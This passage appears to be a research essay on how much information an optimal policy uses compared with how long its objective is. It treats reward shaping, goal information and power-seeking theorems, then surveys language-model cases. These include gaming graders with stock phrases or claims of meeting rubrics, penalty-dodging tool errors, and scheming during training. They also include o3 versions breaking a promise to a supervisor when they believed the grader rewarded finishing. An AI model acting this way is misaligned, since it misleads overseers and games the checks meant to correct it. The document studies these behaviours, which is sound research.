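These sizes are upper limits on description length, and a shorter program might produce the same verdicts. A counting argument ruled that out for the table of 64 random rewards, but none does so here. Still, the grader can distinguish right answers from wrong ones in many subjects, and nobody knows a short program that does this. So if we treat the verdict as the objective, this case shows near-constant behavior earning most of the reward that an elaborate objective offers.

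The model's goal, if it learned any, is unknown. Its replies to these 5,000 questions would be the same whether it learned to write one phrase, learned to write whatever the grader would approve, or learned nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a way to separate such explanations in more capable models. Suppose researchers train a model to believe that its grader prefers one programming style, and the model starts using that style. The model may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that users prefer the style, or the training may have made the style more salient. The researchers therefore also give the user or developer the opposite preference, so the model has to choose between that preference and the grader's. Nobody has reported running this test on the collapsed model, which hardly responds to its input and so may be unable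 to show a preference.

### Was the objective simple all along?

One could object that the grader was in effect rewarding replies for starting with a stock phrase, and that its billions of parameters were irrelevant. On this view, a simple objective led to simple behavior, and there is nothing to explain.

This is right about the best way to earn reward, but it doesn't describe the reward function. Zhao and colleagues compared the grader with human judges on 500 ordinary answers and measured their agreement at 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A program that only looked for the phrase would give very different verdicts on ordinary answers, so the grader was doing much more than that. Similarly, the table of 64 rewards is long even though its best policy is to press one key.

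Whether the grader accepted the same reply also depended on the question. Zhao and colleagues tested it on five sets of questions with fixed replies that contained no answer. It accepted one reply, close to the collapsed model's most common one, 67% to 91% of the time, depending on the set, and another 13% to 77% of the time.

A small change to the grader can remove the advantage of such replies. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on 160,000 graded replies, plus 20,000 opening sentences that they had cut from longer solutions and labeled as wrong. On average, it accepted the replies without answers about 0.1% of the time. Its agreement with the human judges was 0.90, slightly better than the larger grader's. A model would have to answer the questions to earn a high reward from it, unless the tests missed some other exploit. The new grader has about a tenth as many parameters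 as the larger one, yet earning a high reward from it probably requires far more policy information.

The objection is stronger when the grader uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that many criteria, such as a requirement to use clear language, are generic and recur across questions, so template-like answers can satisfy many of them. To that extent, a collection of thousands of rubrics is less elaborate than its length suggests.

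Rubrics add another candidate for "the objective", because the written criteria can differ from both the intention and the verdict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical training run in which strong graders applied the criteria. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Much of the problem in that run was what the criteria left out, whereas the stock phrases succeeded because of faulty grading. In their later tests, Zhao and colleagues instructed general-purpose graders to reject incomplete solutions, but many of these graders accepted replies that contained no solution.

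### Stock moves in other systems

Later reports from AI companies describe milder cases, in which certain tactics earned reward across many different tasks but the rest of the models' behavior still varied.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, a study from Meta and New York University, trained models on science questions, each with its own rubric. One model first imitated replies that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then learned by reinforcement from a grader's scores. Its replies increasingly included claims that they met the criteria, whether or not they did. On one problem, the grader gave full marks to a reply that described a derivation and declared it complete, but 0.648 to another model's reply that contained equations. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for such claims flagged 75.2% of the first model's replies and 1.7% of the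 other's. When the same grader rescored the flagged replies with instructions to ignore the claims, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's fell from 0.894 to 0.889. About half the first model's score therefore came from a kind of statement that could be added to almost any reply.

A model can also learn a stock move that it uses only in certain situations. Cursor, a programming software company, trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a faulty command to read a file. The model learned to make an invalid request when it was likely to fail at a task, and so avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit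 was risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

Both moves resemble the option of giving up in Feng and Zhong's formula problem. The choice between trying and avoiding the task can again carry up to 1 bit, because it depends on whether an attempt looks likely to fail. Asking clarifying questions could have become a nearly constant policy, because the reward never gave the model a reason to stop. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

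OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the stock element was a family of words that included "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI had designed a reward to encourage a "nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favor replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins over replies to the same problem that didn't. Replies with the nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they used the word about 78 times as often as other replies. The habit therefore depended strongly on the personality setting, which is one feature of the state. But it also grew in replies without that setting, even though the reward had never applied to them.

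A stock move may be too rare to affect policy information noticeably. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI classifies it as an exploit of the reward. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns. At that rate, whether the move occurs in a given turn adds less than 0.005 bits to policy information, even if the situation completely determines it.

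Some tests also reward an agent that does nothing. τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks by checking the final state of a database and any text that the reply must contain. If the right decision is to refuse a refund, the database should stay as it is, so an agent that stops immediately can pass without reading the request. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) puts the retail figure at 5 tasks out of 115, or about 4%. This policy uses exactly 0 bits, but it wasn't learned in training; researchers wrote it to check the test.

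Training can also produce very uniform behavior that gets almost no reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that was trained to fix bugs in large code projects and almost never succeeded. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so when all of them score zero, the scores don't show which was better. Within 30 steps, the entropy of the model's output fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its replies shrank to about four tokens, far too few for the edits it needed to write. Someone who saw only the length of the replies could easily confuse this run with the one that Zhao and colleagues describe, where the grader approved nine replies in ten.

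## Many objectives, one policy: added reward terms and goals that call for the same acts

The collapsed model's replies fitted several possible goals equally well. Varied behavior also fits multiple goals, because any policy that is optimal for one objective is optimal for countless others. Some of these objectives are extremely long, and a simple method produces them.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

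Programmers often add small rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a bicycle that must travel along a row of positions to a goal. Each move costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back costs 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever instead of finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a more realistic simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

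Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this risk. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential. Then add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The theorem is that adding the term leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potentials are. If the bicycle's potentials rise by 3 at each position and γ is 1, a move forward still earns 3 extra, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the added term.

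The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added terms, each discounted for its delay, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). A policy can't change its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

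The potential of the last state does not cancel. If γ is below 1 and the process never stops, discounting shrinks this term to zero. If the process can end, the final states should have a potential of 0. Otherwise, with γ = 1, a potential of 50 at one exit and 0 at another would give the agent 50 more reward for using the first exit.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

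### A corridor with a thousand arbitrary numbers

Suppose a corridor has 1,001 cells and the target is the last one. As in the corridor of 11 cells, each step gives a reward of −1, so "always go right" is optimal. We draw a potential for each of the first 1,000 cells at random from the whole numbers 0 to 255, set the target's potential to 0, and add the shaping term with γ = 1.

If the first four potentials are 52, 190, 71 and 140, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 earns 137, the next step right earns −120, and the one after that earns 68. In cell 3, stepping left earns 118, more than the 68 for stepping right. But returning to cell 3 then earns −120, so the detour earns −2 in total, as in the plain corridor. "Always go right" is still optimal, and its policy information is still 0 bits.

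But the objective now takes about 8,000 bits to specify. The list of potentials almost certainly has no description much shorter than that, by the same counting argument as for the table of 64 rewards. Neither does the reward function, because anyone who has it can recover every potential by starting from the target.

The recipe also works for policies that vary. If each potential in the symbol task had a million random digits, the task's objective would be millions of digits long, but its optimal policy would still use 3 bits.

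In a single known environment, we can change the rewards even more freely without changing the optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out every such change in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. We can assign any number to each state as the total reward an optimal agent can expect from there, and then set the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve this total on average and all other actions fall short of it. The shortfalls can be any size, which is why the other entries in the table of 64 rewards could be random.

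The corridor's potentials seem to be mere padding on the objective "reach the last cell". Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the best ones, so it is reasonable to treat the two versions as one goal and count only the length of the shorter one. The table of 64 rewards stays long even after this correction. The next symbol in that task doesn't depend on the key, so potentials can only raise or lower a whole row at once. Subtracting the best possible number from each row still leaves more than 400 of the original 512 bits. Those bits determine how the objective ranks imperfect policies, such as those of an agent whose third key is broken.

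A potential can also contain the solution to the problem. Klassen points out that if Φ is the optimal value function, the optimal value of every state becomes 0. The best action then earns 0 on average and every other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. In Connect Four against a perfect opponent, Böck's table could serve as the potential. The objective would then be enormous to store, but its description length would hardly increase.

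Shaping does affect how an agent behaves while it is still learning, but even then an observer may not be able to tell that the objective is different. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping rewards learns exactly as if it had the plain rewards and had started with the potentials as its initial estimates. For a broad class of learners, the two agents behave identically throughout learning.

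### Goal information

An observer who knows how we built the corridor's objective could try to work out the potentials by watching an optimal agent. The observer would start with 8,000 bits of uncertainty about the objective and still have all 8,000 after seeing the agent step right a thousand times.

van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, introduced a measure for this. Let G be the agent's goal, drawn from a set of possible goals with known probabilities. Goal information is

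I(G;A|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|S,A),

the average reduction in uncertainty about the goal when someone who already knows the state also sees the action. It also equals H(A|S) − H(A|S,G), the amount by which knowing the goal helps to predict the action. The same number therefore measures how much an agent has to take its goal into account and how much its action gives away.

An observer who sees a single action learns on average at most I(G;A|S) bits about the goal, even if they know the policy for every possible goal. This is at most 1 bit when there are two possible actions, and at most 3 bits in the symbol task.

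A sequence of actions can reveal more, but the amounts can't just be summed, because later actions may repeat what earlier ones revealed. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of the 11-cell corridor, and each of the other ten cells is equally likely to be its target. Its first step shows which side the target is on, which is 1 bit. If it then keeps going, each further step only rules out the cell it has just left, and the remaining 2.3 bits come from where it stops.

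van Dijk and colleagues calculated goal information for an agent in a grid of six rooms connected by doorways, where any free cell in the rooms could be the goal. An agent could achieve close to 90% of the best possible performance with half the goal information that the best policy used. The amount also varied from place to place. It was high in the middle of the grid, where the goal could lie in any direction, and low in remote cells, where most goals lay the same way. It peaked some distance in front of the doorways, where routes to different rooms separate. In the doorways themselves it was often lower, since only two moves are useful there.

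They also measured how much of this information was new, meaning that the agent's earlier moves hadn't depended on it. The amount was largest at doorways and corners. An agent in front of a doorway needs to know whether its goal is in the next room and, once inside, where in the room the goal is. Similarly, a bee flying out to feed only needs to know which patch of flowers to head for, and picks a flower when it arrives.

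An agent that minimizes goal information takes the same action for as many goals as it can and delays choosing between them. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that this looks like cautious planning from the agent's side and like concealment from the observer's. The agent doesn't have to intend to be cautious or to hide anything.

Goal information and policy information can be high or low independently, as the next table shows for the eight symbols and eight keys. In each row, the listed goals are equally likely, and the policy information is for an agent with any one of them.

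| Possible goals | Policy information, in bits | Goal information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Press the third key", or the table of 64 rewards | 0 | 0 |
| "Repeat the symbol", or "repeat the symbol, with double points for the first one" | 3 | 0 |
| "Always press key 1", "always press key 2", and so on up to key 8 | 0 | 3 |
| "Press the key k places after the symbol", counting in a circle, with k from 0 to 7 | 3 | 3 |

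An agent that always presses key 5 never varies its behavior, but an observer can tell from a single press which of the eight goals it has. When an agent instead repeats every symbol, its behavior depends on everything on the screen, but the observer can't tell whether it gets double points.

The goals in the last row can mislead an observer who pools data from many agents. Each agent uses 3 bits about the symbol. But if the agents have different values of k and the observer doesn't know which agent has which, every key is equally likely after every symbol, and the pooled policy information is 0. Here k acts like the secret key of a one-time pad, a code that nobody can break without that secret key.

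Goal information depends on which goals the observer considers possible. If the only candidates are "get the coin" and "go right", goal information is 0 in the CoinRun training levels, because both goals require the same moves. In levels where the coin is behind the agent, it can be as high as 1 bit.

### Keeping options open

In the corridor, the objectives called for the same acts because we designed them to. Goals that nobody designed to match may also call for the same acts, because some acts are useful for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves several theorems about when this happens.

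Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to one room or right to a hall that leads to two more. Once it enters a room, it stays there forever. It maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so it goes to the room with the highest reward. Three different rewards can be assigned to the rooms, one each, in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is on the right.

Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions in this sense. They take any reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how often each action is optimal. Their main theorem concerns agents that maximize average reward. Roughly, if the places where an agent could settle after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal in at least as many reassignments as the second. For agents that discount future rewards, they proved a similar result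 that requires a much closer match between what the agent can do after each action. The fork doesn't meet that requirement. An agent that cares only about its next step compares the left room with the hall, and each has the higher reward in half the reassignments.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state, across a range of reward functions. Being switched off gives an agent little power by this measure, because it can't reach any other state from there. Suppose an agent can be switched off or settle in any of 99 other states, and each of the 100 states has a different reward. Across all the ways of reassigning those rewards among the states, being switched off is best in only 1% of cases. An observer who sees the agent avoid being switched off can therefore rule out only 1% of its possible goals, which amounts to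 about 0.01 bits of information.

Behavior that suits many goals can still vary with the situation. Turner and colleagues show that in the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favor staying alive over running into a nearby ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score. Staying alive requires different moves depending on where the ghosts are. The policy information can therefore be high while the moves reveal little about which reward the player is pursuing.

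The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that irregular randomness in an environment can break the symmetry that the main theorem requires. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the result to many non-optimal decision procedures, as long as changing their settings can redirect them toward other outcomes.

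A more serious limitation is that counting reassignments equally doesn't show which goals real systems have. Designers don't pick rewards at random. An engineer who wants a robot to switch itself off after work can reward it for doing so, even if many other reward functions would favor staying on. Turner and colleagues concede a related point but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

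In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. He observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Arguments that AI could disempower humanity depend on the claim that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish that claim.

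The bank example doesn't contradict the theorems, because an agent's reward function can include its scruples. Robbery isn't optimal for someone who would hate to be a bank robber. But the example shows that we can learn little from the theorems about a particular agent without some idea of which reward functions are likely. The theorems also compare options within a given environment, and avoiding a ghost is very different from taking over the world.

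Thorstad also doubts that capable language models would pursue a badly specified goal as crudely as simple agents do. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognize the plan as monstrous, but much weaker evidence about its goal, because models with quite different goals could all have reasons to give that answer.

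### Good behavior in training for another reason

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in a 2023 report on scheming AI systems. Suppose a model wants something its developers don't and understands that it is in training. If it behaves badly, training will change it, and perhaps what it wants. Its best plan may therefore be to do whatever earns a high reward now and pursue its own goal later. Carlsmith contrasts this model, which wants reward only as a means, with one that wants reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks.

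In the ideal case, three models with different goals would agree on the answer to each training question. One model's goal is to answer correctly, another's is to please an accurate grader, and the third's is to perform well in training until it can pursue some other goal. Their policy information would be high, since nearly every question needs a different answer, but goal information would be 0 because the answers wouldn't show which goal a model has.

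Moving the coin during training worked because agents that ran past it missed out on reward. That remedy may not work here. A model that wants to please its grader, and predicts it accurately, gets full marks on every new question that the developers add. (Whether training would produce such a model in the first place, for instance because its goal is simple, is a different matter.)

Real models' reasons are not hidden this well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the July 2026 experiment described below, reports on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Two of these versions reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to bring out such behavior. In one case, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would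 reward even ones.

Written reasoning is not a reliable guide, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. Telling a model what the grader wants doesn't solve the problem either. Some models recognized the conflict as a test and sided with the user because they thought the testers wanted that.

### Making the goals disagree

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI avoided both problems by changing what the models believed. They trained the models on thousands of invented news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other documents describing what a grader and some other party preferred. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the models had no behavior to imitate.

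The preferences concerned matters of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. For each comparison, the researchers trained two copies of the same model. One learned that the grader likes single quotes and users like double quotes, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies in how often they use single quotes:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants them − rate when the other party wants them.

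The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and near zero for one that ignores both.

The method needs two opposed preferences because an earlier design with a single preference failed. The researchers tested that design on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned that a fictional European law required a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

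The main experiment used four versions of o3 from early to late in the run. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional law. Each version required 36 newly trained models, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style features and two directions. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gaps in the grader's favor grew as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in simple Python tasks but uncertain in some of the other tests.

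The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. A model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool that it needs to finish its programming task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap, in percentage points |
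|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

If we treat the implanted belief as part of the state, with both beliefs equally likely, the early version's choice carries 0.02 bits of information about the belief and the late version's carries 0.50. Like the coin's position, the belief about the grader can strongly affect a model's policy without anyone noticing, as long as the belief never varies.

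The late version broke its promise about as often before the researchers changed its beliefs as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the gap therefore comes from the model becoming more honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A model like this could score well on an ordinary honesty test just by guessing correctly what the test rewards.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In simple Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But in the other three tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The researchers blame weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader. Even so, the method failed to identify a known goal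 in those tests.

Another check used models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. The average gap in the grader's favor for one feature of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the gpt-oss-120b version, but only from 2 to 15 in a Kimi K2.5 version. This difference matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

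The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the training failed to instill the beliefs. Training on the documents may change more than the intended belief. A more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.

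The experiment can separate a model that follows its developers from one that follows its grader, but it can't separate Carlsmith's two kinds of reward-seeker. A model that wants reward for its own sake and one that is protecting some other goal would both switch to single quotes if they believed the grader wanted them. Telling these two apart would require implanting a belief about the consequences of grading. A model that pleases the grader only to protect another goal has no reason to continue once it believes the grader's verdicts can no longer affect that goal.

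## What the cases have in common, and when a constant policy is evidence about the objective

The number of bits an optimal policy needs has depended on the rules of a game, a spring, the position of a target and the faults of a grader. In all of these cases, the minimum policy information is zero exactly when the same action, or the same mix of actions, is optimal in every state the agent visits.

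### An action that is never a mistake

As in the corridor, a policy that ignores the state can avoid mistakes only if every action it takes is optimal in every state.

This usually makes the mix redundant, since any one of its actions would do as well alone. The exception among the earlier examples is the corridor without a penalty for steps, where the agent only has to reach cell 6 eventually. No single step is a mistake there, because the agent can always turn back later. But an agent that starts in cell 7 and always steps right never reaches cell 6. A policy of tossing a coin at every step is optimal, but a policy of always stepping left or always stepping right is not.

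The condition applies only to states the agent visits. If every trip to cell 6 starts in cells 1 to 5, "always go right" is optimal and the requirement falls from 1 bit to 0, even though the agent would have to go left from cells 7 to 11.

*A space of goals* compares this kind of policy to following a compass bearing. Once travelers have chosen a direction, they no longer need to know where they are. The bearing takes them to their goal by the shortest route only if it happens to be the right direction at every point on the way.

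When no action is optimal everywhere, there is a simple lower bound on the information an agent needs. Let q be the largest share of states in which any one action is optimal. Then

minimum policy information ≥ log₂(1/q).

To see why, suppose we draw an action at random from everything an optimal agent does, and separately draw a state at random from those it visits. The action is optimal in that state with probability at most q. The agent sees the state and always picks an optimal action. Raising the probability from q to 1 takes at least log₂(1/q) bits of information about the state.

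In the symbol task, each key is correct for one symbol in eight, so the bound and the exact figure are both 3 bits. On the 5 × 5 grid with the target in the bottom right corner, moving right is optimal in 20 of the 24 other cells, so the bound is 0.26 bits and the exact figure is 0.33. With the target in the center, moving right is optimal in 10 cells, and the bound rises to 1.26 bits and the exact figure to 1.33.

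*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) describes the agent as a communication channel, with the state as input and the action as output. A limit on policy information then forces the agent to discard details of the state that have little effect on reward. The length of the objective does not appear in this description, just as it does not appear in the condition or the bound. The reward function matters only through how good it makes each action in each state, and a one-line rule and a table of random numbers can have the same optimal policy.

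### The cases side by side

Short and long objectives both occur with low policy information, and both occur with high.

| Case | Objective | Policy information | What produced the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a symbol | Short | 3 bits, the most that eight keys allow | Rules: each symbol needs its own key |
| Taking counters | Short | 1.19 bits, or 0 with a "take all" action | Rules |
| Connect Four | Short | Unknown, at most 2.8 bits per move | Rules |
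| First choice in the formula problem | Short | Up to 1 bit, the most that two actions allow | Rules: a puzzle in the states |
| Dial with eight positions | Short | 3 bits, or 0 with a strong spring | Dynamics |
| Keeping a deviation bounded | Short | At least 1 bit per step if deviations double, 0 if they halve | Dynamics |
| Corridor of 11 cells | Short | 0 to 1 bit | Target position |
| Table of 64 rewards | Long | 0 bits | Added terms: 256 extra points for one key |
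| Corridor with 1,000 random potentials | Long | 0 bits | Added terms that cancel |
| Symbol task with random potentials | Long | 3 bits | Added terms that cancel |
| Collapsed language model | Long, as far as anyone knows | At most 0.5 bits, for about 90% of the reward | Grader: it accepted one phrase almost everywhere |

We chose several of the cases to fill the table, so it cannot show how common each combination is. Those frequencies matter to an observer trying to infer what kind of objective is behind a constant policy.

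A constant policy can always be explained by a short objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, any policy is optimal under some reward function. One such reward gives 0 for every action the policy might take in a state and −1 for every other action. For an arbitrary policy, this reward is about as long as a list of what the policy does in each state. If the policy always presses the third key, the whole reward is 0 for pressing that key and −1 for anything else.

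But the existence of a short explanation doesn't make it more probable than a long one. The observer also needs to know how often each kind of objective would lead to a constant policy, because such a policy is evidence for a short objective only if short objectives lead to one more often than elaborate ones do.

### Why every policy is optimal equally often

The theorem of Harwood and colleagues assumes an observer who knows nothing about the dynamics and so has a uniform prior, which treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. For this observer, learning the optimal policy for any non-constant reward over states provides n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions. This holds whether the agent maximizes a discounted total, a long-run average or, under a mild condition, a total over a fixed number of steps.

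The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions. Suppose state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 0. In either state, the better action is the one more likely to lead to state 1. Without knowledge of the dynamics, each action is equally likely to be the better one, independently in each state. Each of the four deterministic policies is therefore optimal in a quarter of environments, so learning which one is optimal provides 2 bits. If state 2 is the valuable one instead, the better action is the one *less* likely to lead to state 1, and each policy is again optimal in a quarter of environments.

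Given any two policies and an environment in which the first is optimal, the general proof swaps the effects of the two policies' actions in each state where they differ. In the new environment, the second policy passes through the same states with the same probabilities, and earns the same reward, as the first did in the old one. Every other policy also has a counterpart, so the second policy is optimal in the new environment. Repeating the swap restores the original environment, so the environments in which the first policy is optimal pair off one-to-one with those in which the second is. Under a uniform prior, the two sets are equally probable.

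Ties could invalidate the count, so Harwood and colleagues also show that ties have probability zero. The difference between two policies' total rewards is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because there is always an environment in which the two totals differ. For example, in a state where the policies choose different actions, one of those actions could lead straight to the most valuable state while everything else leads to a random state.

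Each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, which gives the n log₂ m bits. No prior can give a higher average, because the entropy of a choice among mⁿ policies is at most n log₂ m bits.

With 10 states and 4 actions, an observer learns 20 bits about the dynamics, whichever of the 1,048,576 policies is optimal. But if the states are equally likely, the policy information I(S;A) ranges from 0 to 1.97 bits across these policies.

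Harwood and colleagues present n log₂ m as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that an optimal agent needs, though they don't claim to know what form that model would take. The bound seems too strong for a constant policy, because a taped-down switch contains no model of anything. If the switch happens to be optimal, an observer who learns this gains 20 bits, but the information comes from the fact that it is optimal, not from the switch itself.

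*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which many people cite as proof that a good controller must model the system it controls. The "model" in that theorem is just a deterministic policy, which could assign the same action to every state. The paper's own theorem requires an agent that can pursue many goals, and one can estimate every transition probability from the agent's choices between them. For example, if the agent performs optimally on all goals with up to 51 stages, the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most 10 percentage points. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize and that see only part of the state.

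### A constant policy when nobody knows what the actions do

Harwood and colleagues' theorem has a direct consequence for goals, though they don't apply it that way. The calculations that follow are not in their paper.

The strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. An observer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

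Suppose an observer sees an optimal agent press the same one of four buttons in each of ten states, but doesn't know what any button does in any state. One hypothesis is that the agent gets a reward of 1 in state 10 and 0 everywhere else. Another is that every state has its own random reward, written to a thousand digits. By the theorem, under either hypothesis, all 4¹⁰ policies are equally likely to be optimal. Four of them are constant, so the probability of a constant policy is 4/4¹⁰, or 1 in 262,144. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and if the observer thought the first, shorter objective was 100 times more likely beforehand, the odds are still 100 to 1.

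A constant policy would be very surprising in this setting, but equally surprising under every reward. The observer would learn only that the environment is unusual, because one button is best in all ten states. The same reasoning applies to any other feature of the policy. For example, when the states are equally likely, the optimal policy uses 1.75 bits on average, whatever the reward.

The theorem excludes only the reward that is the same everywhere. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that such a reward makes all behavior optimal, so the agent's behavior depends on how it breaks ties. If it always repeats one action, observing a constant policy favors this reward over any other by 262,144 to 1. If it chooses a policy at random, the ratio is 1 again.

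The prior doesn't have to be uniform. Harwood and colleagues show that any prior will do if it stays the same when the actions are relabeled, even when the relabeling differs from state to state. This requirement is demanding because it fails whenever the observer knows that a button does the same kind of thing everywhere, as the left and right buttons do in the corridor.

### A reward for the action itself

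The swapping argument also fails when the reward depends directly on the action. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 every time it presses the third key. Rewiring the keys doesn't change which one earns the reward, so "always press the third key" is optimal in every environment. Learning that this policy is optimal therefore provides 0 bits about the dynamics.

A constant policy can be strong evidence about the reward. Suppose there are ten symbols and four keys, and the keys don't affect which symbol comes next. One hypothesis is that the same unknown key is best for every symbol. The other is that the reward is a table of 40 independent random values. Under the first, the optimal policy is always constant. Under the second, it is constant only if the best keys for the other nine symbols all match the best key for the first, which has a probability of 1/4⁹. The likelihood ratio is therefore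 4⁹, or 262,144 to 1, in favor of the first, shorter objective.

The observer learns nothing from the first symbol. Each new symbol after that multiplies the ratio by 4 if the agent presses the same key, so the ratio is 4 after two symbols and 16 after three. Repeating a symbol adds no evidence, because under both hypotheses the agent would press the same key as before.

A nearly constant policy can still be strong evidence if the agent sometimes slips. Suppose it presses the wrong key 5% of the time, choosing at random among the other three, and the observer sees the same key for nine of ten symbols and a different key for the other. If one key is best everywhere, the probability of exactly one odd press is about 32%. Under the random table it is 120/4¹⁰, or about 1 in 8,700, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2,750 to 1.

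These numbers are easy to overinterpret, because the random table is only one kind of long objective. Adding 256 points to every entry in one column, as in the table of 64 rewards, makes a constant policy as probable as it is under the one-line objective, so the likelihood ratio between those two objectives is 1. A constant policy is therefore evidence for an objective with one dominant action, and for a short objective only to the extent that long ones seldom have such an action.

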